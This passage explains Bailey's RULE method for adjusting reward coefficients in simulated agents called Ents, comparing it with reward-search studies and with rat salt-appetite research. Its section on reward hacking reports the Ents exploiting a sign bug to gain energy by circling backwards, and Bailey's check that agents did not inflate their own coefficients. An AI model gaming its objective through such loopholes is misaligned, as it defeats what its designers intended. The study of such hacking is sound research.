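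Populations that learned with fixed coefficients lasted about 60 per cent longer than those with a fixed policy, but they all still collapsed. A better strategy than coin-chasing was possible under the fixed reward function, since an Ent that skipped some coins could have avoided the −1 for early death and had more time to eat and reproduce. Bailey says that the Ents did not learn to do this before their populations collapsed, though they might have with many repeated attempts.

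The discount factor probably made the discovery harder. At Bailey's setting of γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 2 simulated seconds, but a newborn that chases coins instead of food takes about 10 seconds, or 500 steps, to starve. Discounted over 500 steps, the −1 for dying has a magnitude of less than 0.01, while a coin within reach is worth 0.3. A longer horizon might have helped the populations with fixed coefficients, but Bailey reports no run with one.

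With RULE and no genetic evolution, 83 per cent of populations survived the faster increase and 80 per cent the slower one. Among the survivors, the average coin coefficient fell to 0.04 in the faster runs and 0.03 in the slower ones. The offspring coefficient stayed close to 1, at 0.97, and the food coefficient ended at 0.32. One offspring was worth between three and four coins at the start and about 24 by the end of the faster runs. The Ents still picked up nearby coins, but they no longer abandoned food or a mate to collect coins, and many went uncollected.

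The difference between 83 and 80 per cent means little with so few runs. The difference between RULE and fixed coefficients is much clearer, since 18 of 22 populations survived with RULE and none of 80 survived without it. Some RULE populations shrank badly or died out even though their coin coefficient had come close to zero. Bailey attributes this to chance, because a run of missed matings can wipe out a small, scattered population.

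When genes could also evolve, the outcome depended on the speed of the increase. At the slower increase, evolution and RULE together produced the largest populations in any of the experiments. The Ents became smaller, had shorter maximum lifespans (118 seconds instead of 200) and could reproduce at a much lower body mass. By the end they were collecting nearly all the coins without dying out. At the faster increase, all 12 populations died out, on average sooner than those that had only continued learning. Bailey suggests that when coins are already straining a population, harmful combinations of genes hurt it more than helpful ones benefit it. Once the population starts to shrink, the growing number of coins per Ent wipes it out before RULE can lower the coefficient enough.

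### Vitamins and poison

In the runs described so far, coins do harm only by wasting the Ents' time. In another set of runs, Bailey gave coins direct effects on energy and on the chance of becoming fertile. Coins that increase both are "vitamins", and those that reduce both are "poisons". The coefficient again started at 0.3, and the Ents had already learned to collect coins.

The stronger vitamin added 10 units of energy, ten times what a newborn starts with, and multiplied the chance of becoming fertile by 5. The weaker one added 0.5 units and multiplied the chance by 1.25. All 12 populations, six with each vitamin, survived. The coefficient for vitamins rose to its maximum of 1 in about 4,000 seconds for the stronger vitamin and about 8,000 for the weaker one.

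Meanwhile, the food coefficient fell to 0.13 with the stronger vitamin and to 0.04 with the weaker one, although food was as nourishing as before. RULE would produce this fall because a mother that lives mainly on vitamins has eaten less food than expected for its age, so its offspring inherits a lower food coefficient. A newly valuable component can therefore lower the coefficient of an established one.

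This could be dangerous if the vitamins ran out, which Bailey did not test. The food coefficient would need at least 28 upward steps of 0.0095 in a line of descent to get from 0.04 back to 0.3, while a newborn can go without food for only about 10 seconds. The Ents might still eat in the meantime, because even a small reward can direct behaviour when little competes with it.

Bailey also warns against inferring a population's needs from its coefficients. Suppose the food coefficient rose to its maximum and all the others fell. The real benefit of eating might be that it deprived a rival species of food and so gained the Ents space, even though the population would seem to need food most.

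Each coin of the weaker poison removed 0.5 units of energy and halved the chance of becoming fertile. At the slower increase, 9 of 12 populations survived. Their coefficient for poison fell to 0.01, and they almost stopped collecting it. The survivors' average food coefficient was 0.24, below the starting value of 0.3, although Bailey describes a rise in one example run.

At the faster rate of increase, poison killed all 12 populations, after about 5,000 seconds on average. The paper's results table lists the stronger poison for these runs, which removed 2 units of energy and cut the chance of becoming fertile to a tenth, but a caption in the appendix describes the weaker one. Bailey attributes the extinctions to the poison doing its damage faster than the population could adapt. If the table is right, the poison was also stronger than in the surviving runs, so the results cannot separate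 the effect of speed from the effect of strength.

### Why the coefficient for poison did not become negative

The coefficient for coins can go as low as −1, but even with poison it stopped just above zero. The way RULE works may explain why. Suppose the coefficient had drifted to −0.1, so that Ents expected to lose some reward to poison. A mother that touched no poison would have a total of 0, which is higher than expected, so RULE would raise its offspring's coefficient back towards zero.

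RULE would also go wrong if something useful had a negative coefficient. The mothers that collected the most of it would fall below their expectation and pass on an even lower coefficient. The algorithm moves coefficients in the right direction only while they are positive, so a designer who does not know whether a phenomenon will be good or bad cannot rely on RULE to find the sign.

Indifference was enough to protect the Ents because only the reward for poison itself attracts them to it. The delivery robot, however, drives into the water to deliver parcels, and it changes route only when the water coefficient drops below −0.5. Bailey suggests that agents without offspring could replace themselves with updated versions whenever they meet some condition on resources, so a fleet of delivery robots could in principle use RULE. But the fleet's water coefficient would probably settle near zero,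 so the robots would keep driving through the flood.

### Bailey's check for reward hacking

Under RULE, the Ents' behaviour affects the coefficients of later generations. Training could therefore favour behaviour that raises the coefficients, so that the same activities bring more reward. Bailey looked for this kind of reward hacking in runs with RULE and evolving genes, where the coin supply stayed at 10 per 10 seconds. Every adjustable coefficient except the one for offspring started below its maximum, so these had plenty of room to rise. None rose systematically. Bailey tentatively suggests that the need to survive limits this hacking, because more reward for one activity can leave the Ents less time for others they need.

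The check covers one fairly simple environment, and Bailey leaves open whether agents would find more opportunities to hack in a complex one. The training method also gave the Ents little incentive to hack. PPO credits an action with rewards that the same Ent earns over roughly the next 2 seconds, but most of the benefit of raising a coefficient comes later, in the lives of that Ent's descendants. This short horizon may therefore explain the absence of hacking better than the demands of survival do.

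The Ents did find a loophole when it benefited them immediately. Early in the project, a mistake reversed the sign of velocity in the calculation of the energy used for movement. The Ents quickly learned to gain energy without eating by travelling backwards in tight circles as fast as they could.

The populations with evolving genes that survived the slower increase in coins are a less clear case. They evolved bodies that let them collect nearly all the coins and still reproduce, so they kept the reward from coins and avoided the harm. Bailey calls this "reward co-operation" between the different processes rather than hacking, since the population also thrived.

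### Comparisons with other methods

The experiments compare RULE with the same learning algorithm under fixed coefficients, and Bailey deliberately set the fixed coin coefficient too high. He did not test a population with that coefficient fixed at 0.03, which might have survived just as well. The vitamin runs are better evidence for RULE. From the same starting value of 0.3, the coefficient fell when coins were useless and rose when they were beneficial, and no single fixed value would suit both conditions.

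Bailey also did not compare RULE with rewards for exploration. Novelty search rewards agents for behaving differently from before, and curiosity-driven methods reward them for observations they failed to predict. Bailey expects agents with such rewards to abandon useful behaviour for something newer, but leaves testing this to later work. In the coin experiment, a novelty reward might have drawn the Ents away from coins once coins became familiar, or away from food.

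Earlier work gives a reason to take these rivals seriously. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird in a small grid with three corridors. A worm appeared at the end of one corridor and, once eaten, reappeared at the end of another. The bird could see the worm only after reaching it. A bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and ate almost nothing, much less than a bird that moved at random. The best reward function gave a large weight to actions the bird had not taken recently, and a bird using it ate several orders of magnitude more than one rewarded only for eating.

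Singh and colleagues found this reward function by searching for the one that produced the greatest "fitness", defined as the amount eaten over a lifetime. The search needs an explicit measure of success. Bailey avoids setting one, arguing that the measure would itself direct behaviour and might not suit new conditions.

In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which contained food only during the second half of its life. They tested 54,000 reward functions, and the best one made opening boxes rewarding from the start. The agent spent the first half of its life learning where the boxes were and how to open them, so it could eat as soon as the food arrived. If the reward for opening boxes had been dormant until then, the agent would have started learning this only when the food arrived.

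This preparation depended on the search scoring each reward function over complete lifetimes, including the half with food. The search therefore favoured functions that made the agent practise opening boxes before food appeared. If food had never appeared in any of those lifetimes, every reward function would have scored zero, and the search could not have favoured those that rewarded box-opening.

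Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, came closer to Bailey's approach. Their agents eat, reproduce and die without any explicit measure of fitness. The coefficients for food and movement start near zero, and each newborn inherits its parent's values with random changes and no comparison with an expectation. Each newborn starts with its own untrained policy, so an agent with better coefficients can learn to behave better than its neighbours and leave more offspring. Bailey's agents share a policy, which removes that advantage.

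After 300 to 400 generations, the food coefficient was almost always positive in all five runs, mostly above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. Random changes and selection can therefore be enough to raise an important coefficient from near zero. Bailey did not run a version with random changes in place of RULE, so it is unclear how much the comparison with expectations contributes.

The other coefficients were less predictable. In two of the five runs, the agents evolved a large reward for movement, although movement uses energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this reward helps newborns explore before they have found any food. They also added poisonous food that drained energy, and its coefficient came out positive in most runs. The agents survived because ordinary food was more plentiful and had a larger coefficient. In a smaller world where food was easy to find, even the coefficient for ordinary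 food rarely grew large.

The coefficient for Bailey's poison fell almost to zero, but that poison also lowered fertility and its supply kept increasing, so mistakes led to the loss of far more offspring. When a poison does less harm, as Kanagawa and Doya's does, a population may survive for hundreds of generations with a coefficient of the wrong sign.

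## The experiment with a dormant reward

In the coin, vitamin and poison runs, the Ents had learned to chase coins before conditions changed, so RULE only had to turn an active reward component up or down. In his last experiment, Bailey introduced objects the Ents had never encountered, and the reward component for those objects had not yet affected their behaviour.

### Coins and vitamins for a population that had seen neither

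Bailey retrained the shared policy from scratch in a world without coins until the population could sustain itself. He then set the coin coefficient to 0.001. RULE also needs an expectation for each component, but these Ents had no experience of coins, so he drew the expectations at random between −0.001 and 0.001. The policy kept learning and RULE was active, but genes did not evolve.

He made two runs, dropping useless coins into the world in one and vitamins in the other. The supply followed the faster schedule from the main coin experiment and reached 290 per 10 seconds by the end of the run at 20,000 seconds.

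The Ents picked up a few coins by chance. The coin coefficient and the rate of collection stayed close to zero throughout the run, and by the end the Ents stayed out of the area where the coins fell. The coin supply ended at almost six times the level that had always killed fixed-policy populations that chased coins. It did no comparable damage here because these Ents had never learned to chase coins.

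In the vitamin run, the coefficient and the number of vitamins collected per Ent rose markedly after about 2,000 seconds. The coefficient reached its maximum of 1 at about 15,000 seconds, and the collection rate levelled off. By the end, the Ents had spread evenly over the area where the vitamins fell and were collecting them quickly.

The coin run proves little by itself, since the coefficient would also have stayed near zero if RULE had been unable to change it. The vitamin run rules out that explanation, because it began with the same coefficient. The coin result also agrees with the earlier runs, in which the coefficient fell almost to zero in the surviving populations. Bailey concludes that the original value of 0.3 was artificially high.

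The coefficient took 15,000 seconds, or 75 full Ent lifetimes, to rise from 0.001 to 1. In the earlier runs, which started from 0.3, it reached 1 in about 8,000 seconds even with the weaker vitamin. Activation was slower this time partly because the coefficient had further to rise, and partly because hardly any Ents collected vitamins at the beginning.

Bailey does not say which vitamin he used. Between 2,000 and 15,000 seconds the coefficient rose by about 0.08 per 1,000 seconds, compared with 0.09 for the weaker vitamin in the earlier runs and 0.18 for the stronger one. This suggests that he used the weaker vitamin, if the update steps were the same. Even then, its strength is uncertain, because in the 2024 preprint Bailey lists energy values for both vitamins that are a tenth of the published ones, yet gives the same activation times.

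### Getting off zero

A component at zero causes a problem when RULE compares a mother's total reward with her expectation. The table covers several starting points, using the steps Bailey lists for coins in his main runs, 0.0114 for the coefficient and 0.00113 for the expectation.

| Mother's coefficient | Mother's expectation | Offspring's coefficient if she has no vitamins | Offspring's coefficient if she has one vitamin |
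|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.0005 | −0.0114 | −0.0114 |
| 0 | −0.0005 | 0.0114 | 0.0114 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | −0.0104 | 0.0124 |
| 0.001 | −0.0005 | 0.0124 | 0.0124 |
| −0.0104 | −0.00063 | 0.001 | −0.0218 |

If the coefficient and the expectation are both exactly zero, the component can never activate. A mother could collect 500 vitamins and have many more offspring than her neighbours, but 500 × 0 is 0, which equals the expectation, so RULE changes neither value and her offspring inherit both zeros. Selection does not help, because every Ent in the population has the same two values and passes them on.

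A random expectation lets the coefficient change. The coefficient rises if the expectation is slightly below zero, because a total of zero is then more than expected, and falls if the expectation is slightly above zero. But the second and third rows give the same result whether or not the mother collected any vitamins, so about half the births would push the coefficient for a useful object below zero.

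With a starting coefficient of 0.001, one vitamin earns a reward of 0.001, which is at least as large as any expectation in Bailey's starting range. A mother with a vitamin therefore passes on a higher coefficient, whatever expectation she drew. For a mother with none, the outcome still depends on the draw. The small positive start gives the update a nonzero value to multiply and also biases it upward.

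A mother with one useless coin would also pass on a higher coefficient. Vitamins have a different effect across the population because the Ents that collect them have more offspring. Suppose 100 Ents have inherited a coefficient of 0.001 and an expectation of 0.0005, and 30 of them pick up one object by chance. If the objects are coins and every Ent gives birth once, 30 births raise the coefficient and 70 lower it. If the objects are vitamins and those 30 Ents give birth three times each, 90 births raise it and 70 lower it.

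The expectation keeps the coefficient for coins from drifting far. Suppose a line of descent never picks anything up and every birth falls in the same age band. The first birth takes the coefficient from 0.001 to −0.0104 and the expectation from 0.0005 to −0.00063. The next mother also has a total of zero, but this is now more than expected, so both values return to where they started. They continue to alternate with each birth. Each age band has its own expectation, so the coefficient can move by one step for each band, but it stays near zero.

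With these step sizes, a single object nearly always yields more reward than expected while the coefficient is positive. Once some Ents do pick things up, the coefficient climbs if more than half of the births come from mothers with an object, and drifts back towards zero if fewer than half do.

Learning then adds to the rise in the average coefficient. A coefficient of 0.001 is far too small to draw an Ent away from food, so Ents must first pick up vitamins by accident. Bailey's training settings make this possible by keeping some randomness in the policy throughout. As the average coefficient rises, the policy shared by all the Ents begins to favour vitamins, more mothers have them and more births raise the coefficient. In the discussion of his paper, Bailey himself explains the rise mainly by the variety among lines of descent. Some lines have coefficients well away from the average for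 a while, but these differences last only if the behaviour they encourage is beneficial.

In the last row of the table, RULE moves a negative coefficient for something useful in the wrong direction. The more offspring a mother has because of vitamins, the more Ents inherit the wrong sign. Mothers without vitamins would correct it, but they become rare as collecting spreads. Ents with negative coefficients still collect vitamins because they follow the shared policy, so the wrong value does not make them die out. They can disappear by chance, or the rewards of Ents with positive coefficients can outweigh theirs in training. Bailey does not discuss whether any lines with negative coefficients arose.

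### The missing step sizes

The table depends on step sizes that Bailey lists beside the original coin coefficient of 0.3. He reports no step sizes for the dormant experiment, and his method for calculating them does not work for a dormant component.

The recipe starts with a run under ordinary conditions. Let T be the total of a component's expectations over all age bands, and let n be T divided by the coefficient, which is in effect a count of the things collected. The step for the expectation is T/25, where 25 reflects the number of generations Bailey wanted an adjustment to take. The step for the coefficient is c × T/n², where c is less than 1. In a world without coins, T and n are both zero, so the expectation would never change and the step for the coefficient would be zero divided by zero. A designer therefore has to guess these numbers or take them from another component.

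Scaling the old step down to match the new starting value would not have worked either. The listed step for each of the four currencies is 3.8 per cent of its starting coefficient. With a step of 3.8 per cent of 0.001, a line of descent would need more than 26,000 upward steps to reach 1. Taking that many steps in 15,000 seconds would require nearly two births a second, but Bailey designed the species to have about four offspring per full lifetime.

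The original step of 0.0114 is at least plausible. With steps of that size, the coefficient takes 88 upward steps to get from 0.001 to 1, or one about every 170 seconds. If births in a line came as often as every 50 seconds, the average step could have been as small as about 0.0033, which is still three times the starting coefficient. So whatever value Bailey used, the first downward step would probably have taken the coefficient below zero.

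Starting a component near zero creates a general difficulty, because steps small enough not to flip its sign by mistake are too small to activate it in a reasonable time. A rule could avoid this by taking small steps at first and larger ones later, or by crossing zero only with strong evidence, but RULE's steps have a fixed size.

### What the Ents already had

Bailey says the experiment tests behaviour associated with "previously unseen actions". Coins were new to these Ents, but he had prepared for coins in almost every other way.

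Each Ent sees through 17 beams spread over 80 degrees. When a beam hits an object, the policy network receives the object's distance and type, chosen from a fixed list. The simulation can therefore label a coin as a coin on the first day. The network has no experience of that input, but it does not have to learn that coins are a different category from plants, fruits and other Ents.

The Ents could also pick up objects, put them down and give coins to one another. Picking things up was probably familiar, because they could already collect inedible fruits, turn them into food and earn a reward for the resulting currency. An Ent that habitually picks up fruit is more likely to pick up a vitamin by accident than one that has never needed to pick anything up.

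The network's other inputs include the number of coins the Ent is carrying and its stored energy. The reward function already had a term for changes in the number of coins. Every Ent inherited a place for that term's coefficient, with limits of −1 and 1, and the size of the steps that would change it. The simulation's rules connected vitamins to energy and fertility, and so to the number of offspring, which is the only evidence RULE uses to tell useful objects from useless ones.

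Any dormant component needs a sensor, an action and a source of evidence, and in this experiment the evidence also had to arrive in time. If vitamins had helped only the Ents' great-grandchildren, mothers with vitamins would have had no more offspring than those without, and RULE would have had little basis for raising the coefficient. The population learned for itself only the value of an object that Bailey had already specified.

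### How much two runs can establish

Bailey describes one run of the dormant experiment with coins and one with vitamins, while the other conditions in his study had between 6 and 12 repeats. Neither run appears in his table of repeated runs or in the appendix that plots them. In the main experiment, some populations with RULE survived and others died out under identical conditions, so a second vitamin run might have activated much sooner, much later or not at all.

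The start of activation is also uncertain. In the paper's results section, the rise comes at about 2,000 seconds, but in the discussion the first signs appear at about 1,000. Both could be right if a faint rise came before a marked one. The supply of vitamins grew from 24 to 38 per 10 seconds between those times, so it is unclear how common a new object must be before its component activates.

More seriously, Bailey did not test part of the criterion for success. The Ents must learn to pick up vitamins and must not learn to pick up damaging amounts of poison, but he tested useless coins instead of poison. The criterion is absent from the 2024 preprint, which describes the same two runs, so he may have added it during revision without adding a run with poison.

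Poison would have been a more demanding test than coins, because the Ents would have had to avoid it, whereas indifference is enough for coins. The coefficient would probably have settled near zero, as in the earlier poison runs, and so given the Ents no reason to avoid poison. One dose of the stronger poison removes twice the energy a newborn starts with, so a single pick-up could be fatal. The Ents might have learned to avoid it through the existing penalty for early death, but then the dormant component would have contributed nothing. The experiment therefore demonstrates the activation of a dormant reward but not of a dormant penalty, which the delivery robot needs in a flood.

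The vitamins raise a similar doubt, because the policy could have learned to collect them without any change in the coefficient. Suppose a vitamin makes an Ent fertile and the Ent mates 5 seconds later. Discounted over those 250 steps, the reward of 1 for an offspring is worth about 0.08. Even if the vitamin raised the chance of this by only ten percentage points, taking it would be worth about 0.008 through the offspring component, eight times what the dormant component gives at the start. The network also receives an input for whether the Ent is fertile, which makes the connection easier to learn.

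Such learning could have started the collecting, and the coefficient could then have risen because more mothers had vitamins. A run with vitamins and the coefficient fixed at 0.001 would have separated the two effects, but Bailey did not do one. The rise in the coefficient is therefore good evidence that RULE can activate a component, but weaker evidence that the Ents needed this activation to start collecting.

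Finally, the component was never dormant while RULE was running. Bailey kept the coefficients fixed during the training without coins, and the first ten coins or vitamins arrived at the start of the experiment. A component meant for the distant future would have to stay dormant through many births. During that time, the calculations for mothers without vitamins would apply to everyone, so random expectations would keep moving the coefficient above and below zero. When the vitamins arrived, many Ents could have a negative coefficient for them.

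Setting the expectations to exactly zero and the coefficient to 0.001 would prevent this. Every mother's total would equal her expectation until someone picked up the first vitamin, which would raise the coefficient. So a small coefficient is useful from the start, but the random expectations may do more harm than good if the phenomenon takes a long time to appear.

### Listing rewards in advance or adding them later

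RULE can change only the reward components it already has, and Bailey acknowledges that his choice of seven was somewhat arbitrary and may not suit later changes in the environment. He considers two ways to deal with this, predefined dormant rewards and dynamic reward function expansion, and tested the first.

Expansion needs a way to detect when a new phenomenon might deserve a reward. Bailey suggests that expansion could be triggered when a phenomenon exceeds a certain level of surprise. In the preprint he wrote that how to implement this "remains open", and in the published version he says only that the work does not address it.

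He remarks that expansion approaches the dormant design as knowledge of possible future rewards increases. To see why, suppose a designer knows that vitamins might appear, and has a way to count them and a starting coefficient of 0.001. An expansion mechanism could add this term to the reward function when the first vitamin appears, while a dormant design would include it from the start. The vitamin count is zero until the first one appears, so the two designs give the Ents identical rewards before and after, as long as the dormant coefficient has not drifted in the meantime.

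The options differ more as the catalogue gets shorter. If the designer never imagined vitamins, there is no vitamin component to leave dormant. An expansion mechanism can still detect that something surprising has appeared, but this does not determine what to measure. The Ents might benefit from touching the object, carrying it, eating it or staying near it, and each of these would need a different component. The mechanism would also have to choose a starting coefficient and, with RULE, an expectation and two step sizes. Adding a term to the reward function will not give the policy network an input for the object or an action that uses it if the network lacks them.

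A designer with a long catalogue of components might include all of them. This would take little computation, because the work RULE does at each step grows only in proportion to the number of components. The greater concern is that a process that adjusts rewards might not find the right components among many useless ones. If a designer tried ten values for each coefficient in every combination, two components would require 100 trials and eight would require 100 million.

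In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) tested how irrelevant variables affect a less exhaustive search. He used a small grid world that Singh and colleagues had devised, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Drinking removes its thirst for one step, after which it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Its fitness is the number of steps it spends not hungry, so an agent that attends only to food does badly.

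Niekum used genetic programming, which keeps a population of short computer programs, tests them and produces variations on the better ones. Here each program was a reward function. In the basic version, the programs took only the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs. They did better than the best reward function from an exhaustive search over a limited set of values, partly because they could use values in between.

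He then also gave the programs the agent's two position coordinates. Progress was slower until about the tenth generation, but the search then found slightly better reward functions than it had with hunger and thirst alone. In two further versions he added two or four distractors, which were random whole numbers from 0 to 4 with no bearing on the task, and progress "slowed relatively little". He took this as a sign that such methods may extend to larger problems.

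This is encouraging for a designer considering a few extra components. A longer study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), identifies changing environments as one setting where searching for a reward function may be especially useful. W. Langdon, who catalogued the paper, notes that the improvement seemed slight when the environment stayed the same and larger when it changed or the agents were short-lived.

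A search can rule out distractors more easily than dormant components. Niekum's random numbers varied in every test, so a program that relied on them would tend to score worse immediately. A dormant component for an absent phenomenon doesn't affect any program's score, so the scores provide no basis for keeping or discarding it until the phenomenon appears. Niekum's experiment also had only four distractors in a tiny grid, while a cautious designer might list hundreds of components for a city.

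The agent also cannot influence a random number, whereas it can pursue a useless object. If coins and vitamins fell in the same place and each had its own dormant component, Ents that went there for vitamins would pick up some coins by accident. The vitamins would also help them have more offspring, and RULE would raise both coefficients because these mothers had more of both objects than expected. The coin coefficient might fall again once chasing coins left the Ents with less food or fewer mates, but until then the population would be pursuing something worthless. Such coincidences will occur more often as a designer adds more components. Bailey introduced coins and vitamins in separate runs, so the Ents never had to distinguish between them.

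## Salt hunger in rats

A laboratory rat that runs short of salt for the first time in its life seeks it within a day. Physiologists call this drive sodium appetite. It is a counterpart in nature to an objective specified in advance, because a rat that always gets enough salt may never show it. The rat responds much faster than Bailey's Ents, which took about 75 lifetimes to raise a near-zero coefficient for vitamins to its maximum.

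Sodium appetite is not fully dormant. Many strains of well-fed rats prefer a weak salt solution to plain water and avoid a strong one. Evolution has also fixed how a shortage changes these preferences, which leaves little for a rule like RULE to adjust. The appetite is more like the warehouse robot's fixed penalty for fire, except that the missing phenomenon is a sodium shortage instead of a fire.

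### A lever that predicted disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats that had never lacked salt. A thin tube carried solutions straight into each rat's mouth. When one metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, the rat received a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and nothing followed a third. Pressing the levers had no effect.

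The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of lever and solution, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with a diuretic that flushes out sodium and a hormone that mimics the body's signal that sodium is low. The next day they presented the levers without the solutions, so the rats could not discover that strong salt now tasted good.

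When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not made all levers attractive. Later that day the rats received the strong salt solution again and showed signs of pleasure, such as licking movements, about 40 times as often as before. After several days with free access to salt, they partly lost interest in the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

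The appetite takes time to develop. Rowland (2023), in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, notes that rats given the diuretic lose the sodium within two hours, but their appetite is modest after 3 hours and takes 24 to reach full strength. The instant change in the experiment was in the rats' response to the lever, once they had the appetite.

### Why past reward does not predict the change

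Suppose an animal learns the value V of a cue by moving it a tenth of the way towards each reward r that follows:

V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

If strong salt counts as −1, V is about −0.99 after 50 pairings. The formula has no term for sodium shortage, so the rat should still avoid the lever the next day. Showing the lever without salt would bring V closer to 0 but never above it. Even if the rat tasted the salt each time and it now counted as +1, V would become positive only after seven tastes.

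To approach the lever at first sight, the rat has to store what the lever predicts separately from what that outcome is worth. Robinson and Berridge propose that the brain calculates the value afresh when the animal meets the cue:

value now = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the value learned earlier, κ (kappa) stands for the state of the body and brain, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes later. In the state the rat was trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If r is −1 and the last term is 0, the lever becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 2.7.

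The equation describes the switch but doesn't fully explain it. If κ rose for every cue, the sugar lever and the third lever would have become more attractive too. The change has to apply only to cues for salt, so the rat must remember that this lever goes with a salty taste. Robinson and Berridge make the same point, and they acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a metal lever as desirable.

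They also looked for the change in the brains of 21 other rats by measuring Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after activity. Sodium depletion alone raised Fos in a few areas involved in motivation. The salt lever and depletion together raised it in more areas and by larger amounts. The increase over normal rats reached 1,700 per cent in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in pursuing rewards, and was more than 450 per cent in the area that contains dopamine neurons. In the paper's discussion, however, they mention increases of only up to tenfold.

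These measurements fit the idea that the cue and the rat's bodily state combine when the rat encounters the cue. They are weaker evidence than the behaviour, because none of the four groups the paper lists consisted of normal rats that saw the salt lever or depleted rats that saw a different lever, so some of the increase might come from seeing any familiar lever. Fos also marks which neurons were active, but not whether their activity caused the rats to approach.

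### Earlier evidence that the appetite is innate

In the 1930s, Curt Richter removed the adrenal glands of rats. Without these glands, the body cannot make aldosterone, a hormone that helps the kidneys retain sodium, and the animals usually die. When salt solution was available, Richter's rats drank much more of it, and this kept them alive. But they could have learned over several days that salt made them feel better.

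Later experiments made that explanation less likely. Spector (2015), in *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, describes a test by Handal in which sodium-depleted rats met a pure salt solution for the first time. They began licking vigorously within seconds, even when the solution was stronger than rats normally accept. They did the same with sodium bicarbonate, but hardly touched potassium chloride or calcium chloride. A few seconds is too short for the rats to learn that a drink relieves a shortage. They had tasted some salt in their ordinary food, but Spector considers it safe to assume that they had never recovered from a deficiency by eating salt.

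Krieckhaus and Wolf showed in 1968 that sodium-depleted rats seek sodium even when there is none to taste. They trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink. Three groups received solutions of different sodium salts, and the others received potassium chloride, calcium chloride or plain water. The experimenters then depleted all six groups of sodium, let them drink as much water as they liked, and tested them with a lever that delivered nothing. The rats that had previously received sodium pressed two to three times as much as the others. Another group that had trained with table salt but was not depleted showed no such increase.

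During training, these rats were thirsty but did not need the salt in their drink. They still learned something about it that affected their behaviour later. Psychologists call this latent learning.

Stouffer and White (2005), in *A Latent Cue Preference Based on Sodium Depletion in Rats*, found the same for places. Their rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in a neighbouring one on alternate days. When the rats could choose between the compartments, with no drinks in either, sodium-deprived rats preferred the one where they had drunk salt, and normal rats preferred the other. When the experimenters reversed the groups' states, the preferences reversed too.

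The rats may learn where salt is without learning how to get it. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the neuroscience of motivation, discusses a 1983 experiment by Anthony Dickinson and a colleague. The cage had one door to salt water and another to plain water. For half the rats, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water, and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way round. When the experimenters later made the rats short of sodium, both groups pressed the lever equally often, although only one had ever got salt by pressing it. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that they pressed the lever out of excitement. Krieckhaus and Wolf's experiment cannot rule this out, because each of their groups had only one kind of drink in the cage.

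### What is built in and what the rat learns

Sodium appetite has three parts that appear to be innate: a signal of need, a taste and a link between them. The signal comes mainly from two hormones, aldosterone and angiotensin II, which rise when the body loses sodium. Rowland describes hindbrain neurons that respond to aldosterone. A low-sodium diet gradually activated them, with about 35 per cent active after six days, and two hours with a salt solution reversed the effect.

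The taste of sodium depends on sodium channels in the taste buds. Spector reports that a sodium shortage no longer makes rodents lick more sodium if a drug blocks these channels. The detector isn't perfect, since rats treat lithium almost exactly like sodium, although lithium salts make them ill. It also responds to salt in the mouth, not to the amount in the body. In an experiment Rowland describes, depleted rats received enough salt to cover their deficit, either by mouth or directly into the stomach. The rats that received it by mouth later drank about 2 millilitres of salt solution. Those that received it into the stomach still drank about 3 millilitres up to four hours after the dose, and their appetite took 16 hours to fall as far.

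The innate link turns the taste from something to avoid into something to seek. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this by making the reward for salt depend on how far the body is from a target level of sodium. In a simple version, the reward is the reduction in that distance. If the target is 10 and the level is 6, two units of sodium reduce the distance from 4 to 2, for a reward of +2. At a level of 10, the same two units take the body past the target, for a reward of −2. The reward changes sign without any trial and error. The real link is more complicated, since depleted rats still prefer moderately salty solutions to very salty ones. In a reply to an earlier post by Byrnes, Ben Smith argues that a single signal of need cannot explain this preference, but several signals together can.

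The rat has to learn where salt is, because no gene could specify that a particular lever in a laboratory would come before a salty taste.

The innate link does not affect every kind of behaviour. In an experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that Byrnes describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge similar failures with salt when rats have to rely on what an action used to produce. Byrnes thinks delay may explain the difference. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, salt reached the rat's mouth as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to walk to their drink.

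Byrnes also raises the possibility that the appetite is partly learned. Laboratory rats might occasionally have been slightly short of salt, eaten slightly salty food, and generalised from that experience. This is hard to exclude, but Rowland gives a reason to doubt it. Rats on ordinary food tolerate a sodium deficit of about 0.8 milliequivalents without taking in much salt, so small everyday shortages may be too mild for them to learn from.

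### Kittens and thiamine

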